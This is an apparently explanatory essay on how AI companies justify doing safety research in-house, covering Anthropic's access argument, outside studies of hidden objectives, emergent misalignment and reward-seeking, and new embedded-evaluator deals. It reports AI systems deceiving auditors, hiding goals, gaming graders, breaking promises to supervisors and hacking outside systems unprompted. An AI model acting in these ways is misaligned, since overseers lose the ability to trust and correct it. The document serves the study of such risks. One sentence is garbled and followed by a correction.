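# How AI companies and their researchers defend doing safety research in-house

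## The argument that safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable AI models in the world and employ researchers who study whether those models are safe. Some of these researchers train models to behave better, while others look for the failures that remain after training. Critics suspect that an employer with models to sell will shape what its researchers ask, find and say in public, and some compare the arrangement to the tobacco industry's funding of health science. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, experts and former government evaluators said that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules in an unregulated market. A day later, as Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of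 accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The companies' leaders and researchers defend in-house safety research on three grounds. They argue that the research needs the most capable models, which the companies have, and that the companies publish what they find. They also argue that outsiders can check the research through external review, in which people a company does not employ assess its models or safety claims.

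A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a frontier model from 2023 is an ordinary one today. Safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended and checking whether they do. Capability research makes AI systems better at tasks in general. Capture happens when the interests of those who fund or employ a field's researchers shape its questions, findings or public statements. Safetywashing means presenting capability work or ordinary business as a contribution to safety.

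The last charge can be hard to settle because the same work may serve both safety and commercial ends. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The method made models better behaved and easier to sell, and people in the field argued for years over whether it was really safety research.

### The case in "Core Views"

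According to the access argument, researchers can do important safety work only on frontier models, so the field needs institutions that have them. The central text for this argument is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, which the company published in March 2023 to explain its strategy.

The argument starts from the claim that scientists progress quickly when they can keep testing their ideas against the thing they study, and that there are too many possible AI systems and failures to work through by theory alone. Anthropic cites the history of neural networks as an example. Theorists long assumed that networks might fail to learn because they would get stuck in local minima, settings that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. That worry proved largely misplaced, while adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a network misreads them) came as a surprise.

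Anthropic grants that nothing in the argument so far requires a frontier model. Safety research could conceivably go well on small, cheap models, but the company does not believe it will, because large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes after sudden changes that nobody predicted. It then gives four more specific reasons.

Some of the most serious dangers might arise only in systems near human level. To study models that deceive by behaving well in tests and badly in real use, researchers need a model that can tell the two apart. Some safety methods also work only with capable models. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written set of principles. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge. Both methods require a model that can spot flaws in an answer, so researchers would learn little about either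 from a failed trial with a weaker model.

The other two reasons concern prediction and proof. People worry mostly about future models, so researchers need to know how a method's effects change as models grow. A trend measured only on models far smaller than the largest existing one is a poor guide to the next. On three-digit addition, for example, smaller language models got almost every sum wrong, while a larger one got about 80% right. The other reason is that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody has to be able to show it, and Anthropic expects that only work on large models can produce compelling enough evidence.

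The point about methods and the point about trends seem to me-too weak models hard to dispute.

*(Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should read "The points about methods and trends are hard to dispute.")*

The claim about near-human dangers is more of a conjecture, and part of Anthropic's own research plan is in tension with it. The company proposed to study deception and strategic planning by deliberately training those traits into small models too weak to do harm, and to avoid such work on models capable of serious harm. So researchers can learn at least something about dangerous behaviour without a frontier model. Anthropic would probably answer that a planted trait may not resemble one that arises unprompted in a larger system, and that someone must eventually check the small-model predictions on full-size models.

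If safety research needs large models, somebody has to build them, and Anthropic called this a difficult trade-off. Research done for safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic did not estimate how large either risk was. It said that it generally did not publish its capability research, to avoid speeding up the field, and it promised to let an outside organisation evaluate its models.

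Whether the safety benefits of working on frontier models outweigh the risks depends on how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to give an AI system goals and behaviour that match what people want. Anthropic did not assume one answer and instead described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques such as human feedback and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient, and the main risks are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic expects its research to matter most in this scenario. In the pessimistic one, nobody can reliably control a system more capable than its makers. The company's job would then be to gather evidence of this and warn the world's institutions so that they could stop such systems from being built.

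Anthropic adds that pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. It concludes that developers should act as though they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have good evidence that they are not.

### Four steps that can fail separately

As a defence of a company, the access argument needs more than a claim about research. It has four steps:

- (a) Important safety research needs frontier models.
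- (b) Only the developers of those models can provide the access.
- (c) A developer that wants to do the research must compete at the frontier.
- (d) The gain in safety outweighs the speed that the extra competitor adds.

Most of the reasoning in "Core Views" supports (a). A person can accept all of it and still reject any of the others.

Anthropic argues in a footnote that it has to develop models itself. Its reason is that sending a model questions and reading its replies, as a paying customer can, is not enough for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or reinforcement learning. But much of that work requires the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and enough computing power to use them. Anyone with both can inspect and retrain the model, whether or not they built it. A developer could in principle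 share the weights with a university or a government institute under strict security. It might refuse for fear of theft or of losing trade secrets, and a rival would have little reason to help Anthropic in particular, but laws or contracts could change these incentives.

Anthropic also argues that research alone is not enough, and that an organisation must know how to build the latest safety findings into real systems quickly. This is a better reason for having safety researchers inside a developer, but it does not rule out outsiders doing the research.

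Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed. Until then, the company had a very capable model to study that it was not selling.

That may be too expensive to do today, though. In 2023 Anthropic observed that training a leading system still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, which suggests that governments could have paid for one. By October 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, was counting deals for $500 billion in compute among the company's questionable decisions, in a list that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It is hard to see who but customers and investors would pay for compute on that scale. So (c) may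 well be true now, but because of the cost of training rather than anything safety research requires.

Step (d) is a comparison that depends on what would happen without Anthropic. If rivals would reach the same capabilities a few weeks later anyway, the world loses little time because of Anthropic's presence, and even modest safety findings might justify it. If instead its models spur rivals to spend more and release sooner, the loss could be much larger than the time saved on any one model. The case for (a) doesn't show which of these is true.

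### The race to the top

The main argument for (c) comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who holds that a leading company's good safety practices put market-like pressure on its rivals to match them. He calls this the race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he stresses that he does not mean a rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone publishes them, and detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry.

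Amodei's most concrete example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

The mechanism is plausible, and it does require a company that talented people might choose over OpenAI or Google. But the evidence for it is thin. A chief executive recalls the example without naming the practice or the rival, and becoming interested in a practice is not the same as adopting it. A critic's concession is stronger evidence. CA23 (2026) calls Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, but grants that the company has probably improved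 some of its competitors' safety practices.

Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, though he adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for others. He also admits that being ahead accelerates the field. The lead that gives a company more influence in (c) therefore makes (d) harder to satisfy. He says Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly.

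Anthropic has also put the point more bluntly. On 29 September 2026 it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact on safety controls, along with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to Calvin's list in Mowshowitz, Anthropic commented afterwards that "you can't do safety from second place". Taken literally, the comment contradicts Amodei's footnote and would mean that nobody at OpenAI or Google DeepMind could do safety work while Anthropic was ahead. A more charitable reading is that only the leader can slow down without handing the lead to someone less careful.

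Amodei replied to Calvin on X on 21 October. According to Mowshowitz, he agreed that the remark and two other items on the list "could have been handled better", and he took responsibility. But in the same reply he stood by the idea behind the remark, writing that the forces that drive the race to the top are "hugely more effective if ...". This is a weaker claim than the remark, since several companies can be at the frontier at once.

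### When slowing down makes sense

If frontier models are so informative, researchers could stop at the current ones and study them properly. People have called for a pause since 2023. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) replies that a pause made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. In his view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so slowing down to study their alignment risks felt like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

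He has since changed his mind, because AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies to take enough time over safety, and outside evaluators to confirm that they do, but he does not want to halt training.

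The bacteria comparison supports (a), since it implies that researchers can learn little about the dangers of strong models from weak ones. But it weakens the case that Anthropic made in 2023, because the frontier models it said it needed then would be the bacteria in this comparison. Part of that case still holds, since researchers could develop methods on those models and measure trends. Anthropic could also say that it had to be at the frontier then to be there now, but that is an argument for (c).

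If today's models can keep safety researchers busy for years, the research does not yet need the next generation of models, and (a) is not a reason to hurry towards it.

### If alignment is hard, or the lead is short

Anthropic's "Core Views" argues for studying large models partly because nobody can predict what will emerge in them. An early objection, raised in forum discussion of the essay, was that this unpredictability makes scaling up riskiest if alignment is hard, since a developer cannot predict when a dangerous ability will appear or whether it will appear gradually. A surprise would do little harm in an optimistic scenario, but in a pessimistic one the first clear evidence of danger might come very shortly before the disaster. On this view, a prudent empiricist would stop, work out how the abilities of existing models arose, and build the next model only after learning to predict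 it. The objectors also complained that with three scenarios to choose from, Anthropic could always find one in which scaling was right.

The best reply is that warning signs may come before the ability to do great harm. A model may try to deceive people before it is good at it, and researchers can look for such attempts in weaker models or early in training. Anthropic also invested in interpretability, hoping it would distinguish a model with good aims from one that behaves well only during tests. It thought interpretability would turn this from a nearly impossible task into a "merely very difficult" one. If one company alone stopped building frontier models, the surprises would still occur at a rival that might not be looking for them.

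Events in 2026 lend the reply some support, because people noticed the OpenAI agents misbehaving badly while the agents were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Yet Amodei fears that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, there is little time between warning and danger, which strengthens the objectors' case for stopping early. The point about rivals holds only if they would have reached the frontier about as soon without Anthropic's competition, which is step (d) again.

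The November critique on LessWrong, CA23, infers Anthropic's strategy from its conduct. On this reading, the company would race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead over rivals to do alignment research. After that, it would let AI rapidly improve AI and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step meant to secure the world against dangerous AI. A company one month ahead can pause for only about a month before a rival catches up. CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be shorter than that, which would leave too little time for a research programme that needs years.

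There is some evidence that larger leads have existed. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026, delayed general release until June while it strengthened cyber safeguards, and so probably gave up much of a lead of several months. This shows that the company was willing to give up a lead, but also how quickly a lead can disappear. Anthropic used the time for safeguards against misuse, which is a narrower problem than alignment.

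A stronger answer to CA23 is that careful companies would not need a lead if everyone slowed down together. Amodei proposes that the industry coordinate its pace, first among democratic countries and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian ones. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, would check that each company kept its commitments. Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators without waiting for other companies. It cannot carry out the rest of the proposal alone, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination face legal obstacles and would require government support. Basu describes the White House accord as a deliberately light-touch exercise in self-regulation, and Amodei called it only "a start".

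So8res (2026) argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that those who build superintelligence because they expect to do it more safely than their competitors have an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make the race seem unavoidable, and that Anthropic is falling short of this duty. Amodei's November essay at least attempts such a change by outlining legislation that would pace frontier development and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such binding rules would let a company slow down without first winning the race, though only in the countries that adopted them.

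## What experiments show about how much access the research needs

Published studies can partly test whether important safety research needs frontier models (a) and whether only their developers can provide the access (b), because a study usually shows what access it required. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an open question how much research each depth of access allows. Later work has partly answered it.

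### Levels of access

The usual terms come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send a system inputs and study its outputs. White-box access is full access to the weights, to the activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it works) and to fine-tuning. Grey-box access lies in between. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built the system. For the studies below, it is more useful to ask which of these things the researchers could do:

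- Query the model, as any customer can.
- Fine-tune it through the company's service. The researchers upload examples, the company trains a copy on them, and the researchers query the copy without ever seeing its weights.
- Hold the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can do this with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published them.
- See the training data and the checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at intermediate stages of training. Publishing the weights reveals neither.

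Outsiders who assess frontier models can usually only query them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products. Even evaluators invited by a company often get black-box access, little technical information and days rather than weeks, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and the UK government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

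### Four teams and a hidden goal

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the closest thing to a controlled test of access, a game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue a goal and hide it, and four teams who did not know the goal tried to find it.

The goal was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training. The model read invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films or include needless decimal places. It then learned to exploit these biases and to deny doing so.

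*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without access to the data failed. An ordinary customer of an AI company also lacks that access.

So access matters, but the game does not show that the auditor has to be an employee, because an outside auditor could search the same samples just as well. One failure among four teams is also weak evidence, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky, and people who know the answer cannot play again.

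Anthropic avoided this problem by giving the game to AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, a single agent found the goal 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data mattered most to the agents' success. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may overstate the agents' ability.

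Outsiders can now study a similar model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the original from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and released the copy with its training data. Simple black-box techniques failed on the copy. Asking the original model to continue a text about "the assistant" had revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of samples, but on the copy the rate was close to zero. A publicly available interpretability tool identified an internal feature that was active when the copy exploited a bias. Nobody repeated the auditing game with the copy, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have recognised what the feature meant.

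The AuditBench results are less favourable to weight access. The benchmark has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and most of its published results come from versions of Llama 3.3 70B. An AI investigator tried to find each model's behaviour using 13 sets of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% when a second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools for reading the model's internals helped with some targets but never matched the best black-box tools. On the models trained hardest not to confess, the internals tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

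In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict how changing a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Similarly, agents with tools that read activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

These results weaken one part of Anthropic's case, because current interpretability tools do not always find more than persistent questioning does. But the best black-box methods still need more control over the input than a chat window gives, and AuditBench did not test access to training data, which the human teams had relied on heavily. AuditBench also planted its behaviours through narrow fine-tuning, which may make them easier to find than faults that arise on their own.

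### A discovery made outside

Jan Betley and colleagues made one of the best-known recent discoveries in safety research while working outside the large AI companies. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The models' answers to questions unrelated to code then included malicious advice and arguments that AI should enslave humans.

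*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the insecure code came with an educational purpose. This suggests that the models picked up something about the apparent intent behind the code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) later replicated the effect on GPT-4o, measuring a rise of 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and 13.4 points on a broader test of alignment.

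The researchers needed only a fine-tuning service for GPT-4o, but they still depended on AI companies. OpenAI could have withdrawn the service, and the insecure code came from a dataset in an earlier study led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic.

OpenAI researchers then looked for the cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as training on insecure code. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, and in versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini without the usual safety training.

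To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's own pre-training data. They then took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that had grown most active after the harmful fine-tuning, and turned each one up inside the model. Ten features stood out, and they called the strongest a "toxic persona". Turning it up made a normal GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down made a misaligned one behave better. They also found that fine-tuning on only 200 harmless samples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

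No outsider could have run that study on GPT-4o, because it required the weights, the pre-training data and unreleased versions of the model. But outsiders at the University of Bonn were able to test its explanation on other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used four open-weight models of 7 to 27 billion parameters and sparse autoencoders that other researchers had published. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, while copies trained on good advice almost never did. Turning up a single feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B raised the rate of misaligned answers from near zero to 62%.

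The Bonn group then investigated where the features come from, which earlier work had left open. The developers of the four models had not disclosed their pre-training data, so the group searched a million web documents from an open collection instead. The documents that activated the features most were often stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts did not reliably produce misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did. Without the real data, the group could not trace a feature to the documents that had produced it, which a developer could at least try to do.

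Outsiders discovered the effect, OpenAI explained it with materials that only OpenAI had, and university researchers confirmed most of the explanation without those materials. For this line of research, (b) holds only for the parts that depend on undisclosed data and unreleased models.

### Whether small-model results carry over

Betley's team may have been lucky in its choice of models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested the insecure-code recipe on 12 open-weight models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. Only Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, both very large, showed the effect consistently, and six models never showed it. A researcher who had tried the recipe only on small models could easily have concluded that there was nothing to find, which is a point in favour of (a).

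Yet the effect also occurs in small models. The Bonn models were fairly small, and Vetter and colleagues cite earlier work that reproduced it in models with fewer than a billion parameters, so the choice of training data seems to matter a great deal. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) ranks models by how far harmful fine-tuning shifts their behaviour and finds no clear relationship with size. A 14-billion-parameter Ministral model shifted most, much more than Llama 3.3 70B, while the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 shifted almost equally.

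Large open-weight models have so far been reasonable substitutes for closed ones. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a follow-up by Betley and others, researchers trained models on insecure code mixed with harmless examples. The models looked well behaved in standard tests but misbehaved when their instructions mentioned coding. The pattern was the same in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in both GPT models and in two large Qwen models after training on insecure code. The researchers did all the training through fine-tuning services, including Tinker for the Qwen models, so they did not need to run a large model themselves.

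Other safety results change more regularly with model size. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) studies models trained repeatedly on their own outputs, which are produced with an extra cue in the prompt. In one experiment the cue was only the word "Excellent". Across six Qwen3 models, the resulting increase in compliance with harmful requests grew steadily with size. The 0.6-billion-parameter model became slightly safer, whereas the 32-billion-parameter model got worse by 64% and 65% on two standard tests. Part of the difference is because the small models complied more to begin with and had less room to get worse. Even so, someone who tested only the smallest model would have wrongly concluded that the training improves safety.

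The effect of model size can also reverse from one generation to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares Google's larger Gemini Pro models with its smaller Flash models on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Pro was more sycophantic than Flash in the 2.5 generation, with an average score of 1.94 against 1.71, but slightly less so in the 3.0 generation, at 1.46 against 1.53. Size alone cannot explain this reversal, so Google's changes in training probably mattered more.

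*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) surveys the wider literature and finds that some safety properties improve with scale, some worsen, and many are flat or mixed. In one family of image-reading models it cites, reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7% as the models grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, while visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3%.

This supports a modest version of (a). Researchers can discover a problem on a small model, but someone has to check it on a large one before anybody relies on the result. Most of these checks required only queries, a fine-tuning service or published weights, so they provide little support for (b). The steepest trends also come from models of 72 billion parameters or fewer, and they may not continue in frontier models.

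### What only the developer had

The clearest case for (b) is Apollo Research and OpenAI's study of reward-seeking, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's work. A model that learns to get high scores from the grader can look just like one that does what its developer wants, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. The study found a way to tell these models apart.

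They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards some feature *f*, say double quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy learned the reverse. Neither set of documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce *f*:

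gap = rate of *f* when the grader wants it and the leadership does not − rate of *f* when the leadership wants it and the grader does not

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers used the difference in log-odds instead, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further.

They applied the method to four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, all without safety training, and fine-tuned 36 copies of each. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gap changed much less when the documents set users against the leadership, or either against a fictional EU law. So the model had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than to authorities in general.

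The same thing happened in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 points to 78. These results come from one run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks, and the rise was weaker and less certain on two of the four main coding tests.

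Outsiders could have done much of this work. The researchers also tested open-weight models that Redwood Research, an independent safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one measure of coding style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Outsiders could also run reinforcement learning on an open model and save checkpoints. But only OpenAI could supply the checkpoints showing how the tendency grew during one of its own production runs.

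This doesn't show that the researchers had to work for OpenAI. Apollo's Alexander Meinke proposed the research direction and supervised the project, while Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI did most of the training. The study also didn't need a frontier model. By July 2026 o3 was an old model, and METR, another outside evaluator, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside researchers lacked a private record of training, which a developer could share for its older models at less commercial risk.

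*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account for OpenAI's blog, recommends looking for reward-seeking during training as well as after deployment. Only the developer's staff and people they give access to, such as embedded evaluators, can do this during a new frontier model's training.

### The studies nobody sees

These examples are a selected sample, because researchers publish what their access allowed them to do. A team that wanted o3's checkpoints and could not get them has no study to publish, so counting successful outside studies makes access look less important than it is. In-house studies can make it look more important than it is, because researchers inside a company use whatever is available, whether or not the result depends on it. For example, OpenAI used GPT-4o's pre-training data to find the persona features, but the Bonn group found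 similar ones in other models without such data.

A fairer test would give many auditors the same problem but different levels of access, as Marks and colleagues did with four teams. AI agents make it practical to run many audits. Sheshadri and colleagues used them to run 16 investigations for each combination of model and tools. Researchers would still need the developer's consent to run such a test on a frontier model and give some auditors its training data and checkpoints.

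## What the companies publish, withhold and let outsiders check

The publication rule in "Core Views" was that Anthropic would share its safety research and keep most of its capability research private.

In the same essay, Anthropic divided its safety research into "alignment science", which tests whether models are really aligned, and "alignment capabilities", which develops new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. It granted that new training methods often have economic value, which makes it hard to separate safety research to share from advantages to protect. Someone at the company has to make that decision for each result, and outsiders see only what the company releases.

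The rule has another weakness, which matters more now than it did in 2023. Some facts about capability are also facts about risk. For example, a company that follows the rule faithfully may withhold information about how much AI speeds up the building of its own successors.

### What a count of papers can show

One way to check the claim that companies publish openly is to count papers by subject. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from OpenAI's o3-mini model, the researchers identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, about one in eight, and sorted them into eight subjects. They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses,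 such as medicine and finance, and with problems such as misinformation.

Strauss and colleagues found that company research had increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, which mostly happen before a model's release, while attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, had declined. They also found large gaps in research on healthcare, finance, misinformation, persuasive or addictive features, hallucinations and copyright.

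A critic who suspects capture would predict roughly this pattern, since research on addictive features or copyright could drive away customers or lead to lawsuits. But people who join an AI company because they fear advanced AI would also choose to study alignment, without any pressure from above. The gaps matter whatever the reason, because universities can't easily study addictive chatbots without records of how people use them, and the companies hold those records. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers more access to them.

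The count leaves out every paper that a company stopped or that a researcher never bothered to write. It also treats a paper that exposes a serious flaw the same as one that reports a small improvement. Keyword searches miss papers that discuss a subject only in the main text, and the sample ends before most of the events described in this section. Information about unpublished papers has to come from people who worked at the companies.

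### Papers held back and people who left

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One person said DeepMind had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like a hostile act. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security vulnerabilities and said it publishes them under a responsible disclosure policy. DeepMind said its new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish.

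The embargo is similar to Anthropic's own rule, since both hold back work that would help competitors. The allegation that a paper was blocked is more serious because it concerns a safety finding, but it rests on an anonymous account that someone else disputes.

Wired reported in December 2025 that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI with a parting message to colleagues about a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's de facto advocacy arm. Other sources told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was putting AI into the world. OpenAI defended its economic research as rigorous. Economics is not safety research in the sense used here, but the case shows how pressure could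 affect research without anyone falsifying a result, if a company lost interest in certain questions.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit in autumn 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to an October story by Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson was unusually well placed to compare the published reports with what people inside knew. But readers can't tell from a complaint about culture which report, if any, they should distrust. For readers to know that, someone outside the company has to see the evidence behind a report and be free to say what is wrong with it.

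### Outside review before October 2026

Anthropic quickly kept its 2023 promise of outside evaluation, at least formally. The nonprofit METR lists its engagements in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The earliest, which involved both Anthropic and OpenAI, covered Claude and GPT-4 and is dated nine days after "Core Views". In its account of external testing, OpenAI says it has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4, and had them test GPT-5 for scheming and attempts to escape oversight.

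For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose in the public report.

The companies kept considerable control over what the public read. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one staff interview and ten business days of access to the model. METR (2026) drafted the summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic had even more control over a review that METR published in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk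 Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

An unused veto can still influence what a reviewer writes, but METR publicly criticised Anthropic before the terms improved. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on risks from automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about the overall risk. METR also said Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

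### The new agreements

Amodei promised in September to accept embedded evaluators, and on 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive material, but it cannot veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

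Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced more limited agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

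| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, with internal tools | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Scope | Risk assessments of models and safety practices | OpenAI's tests of alignment after training |
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December |
| Payment | None, though Anthropic supplies free use of its models | None, though OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
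| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for a delay; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research has a longer engagement, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six people will spend four months examining training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of its models for attempts by the models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. Apollo has the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

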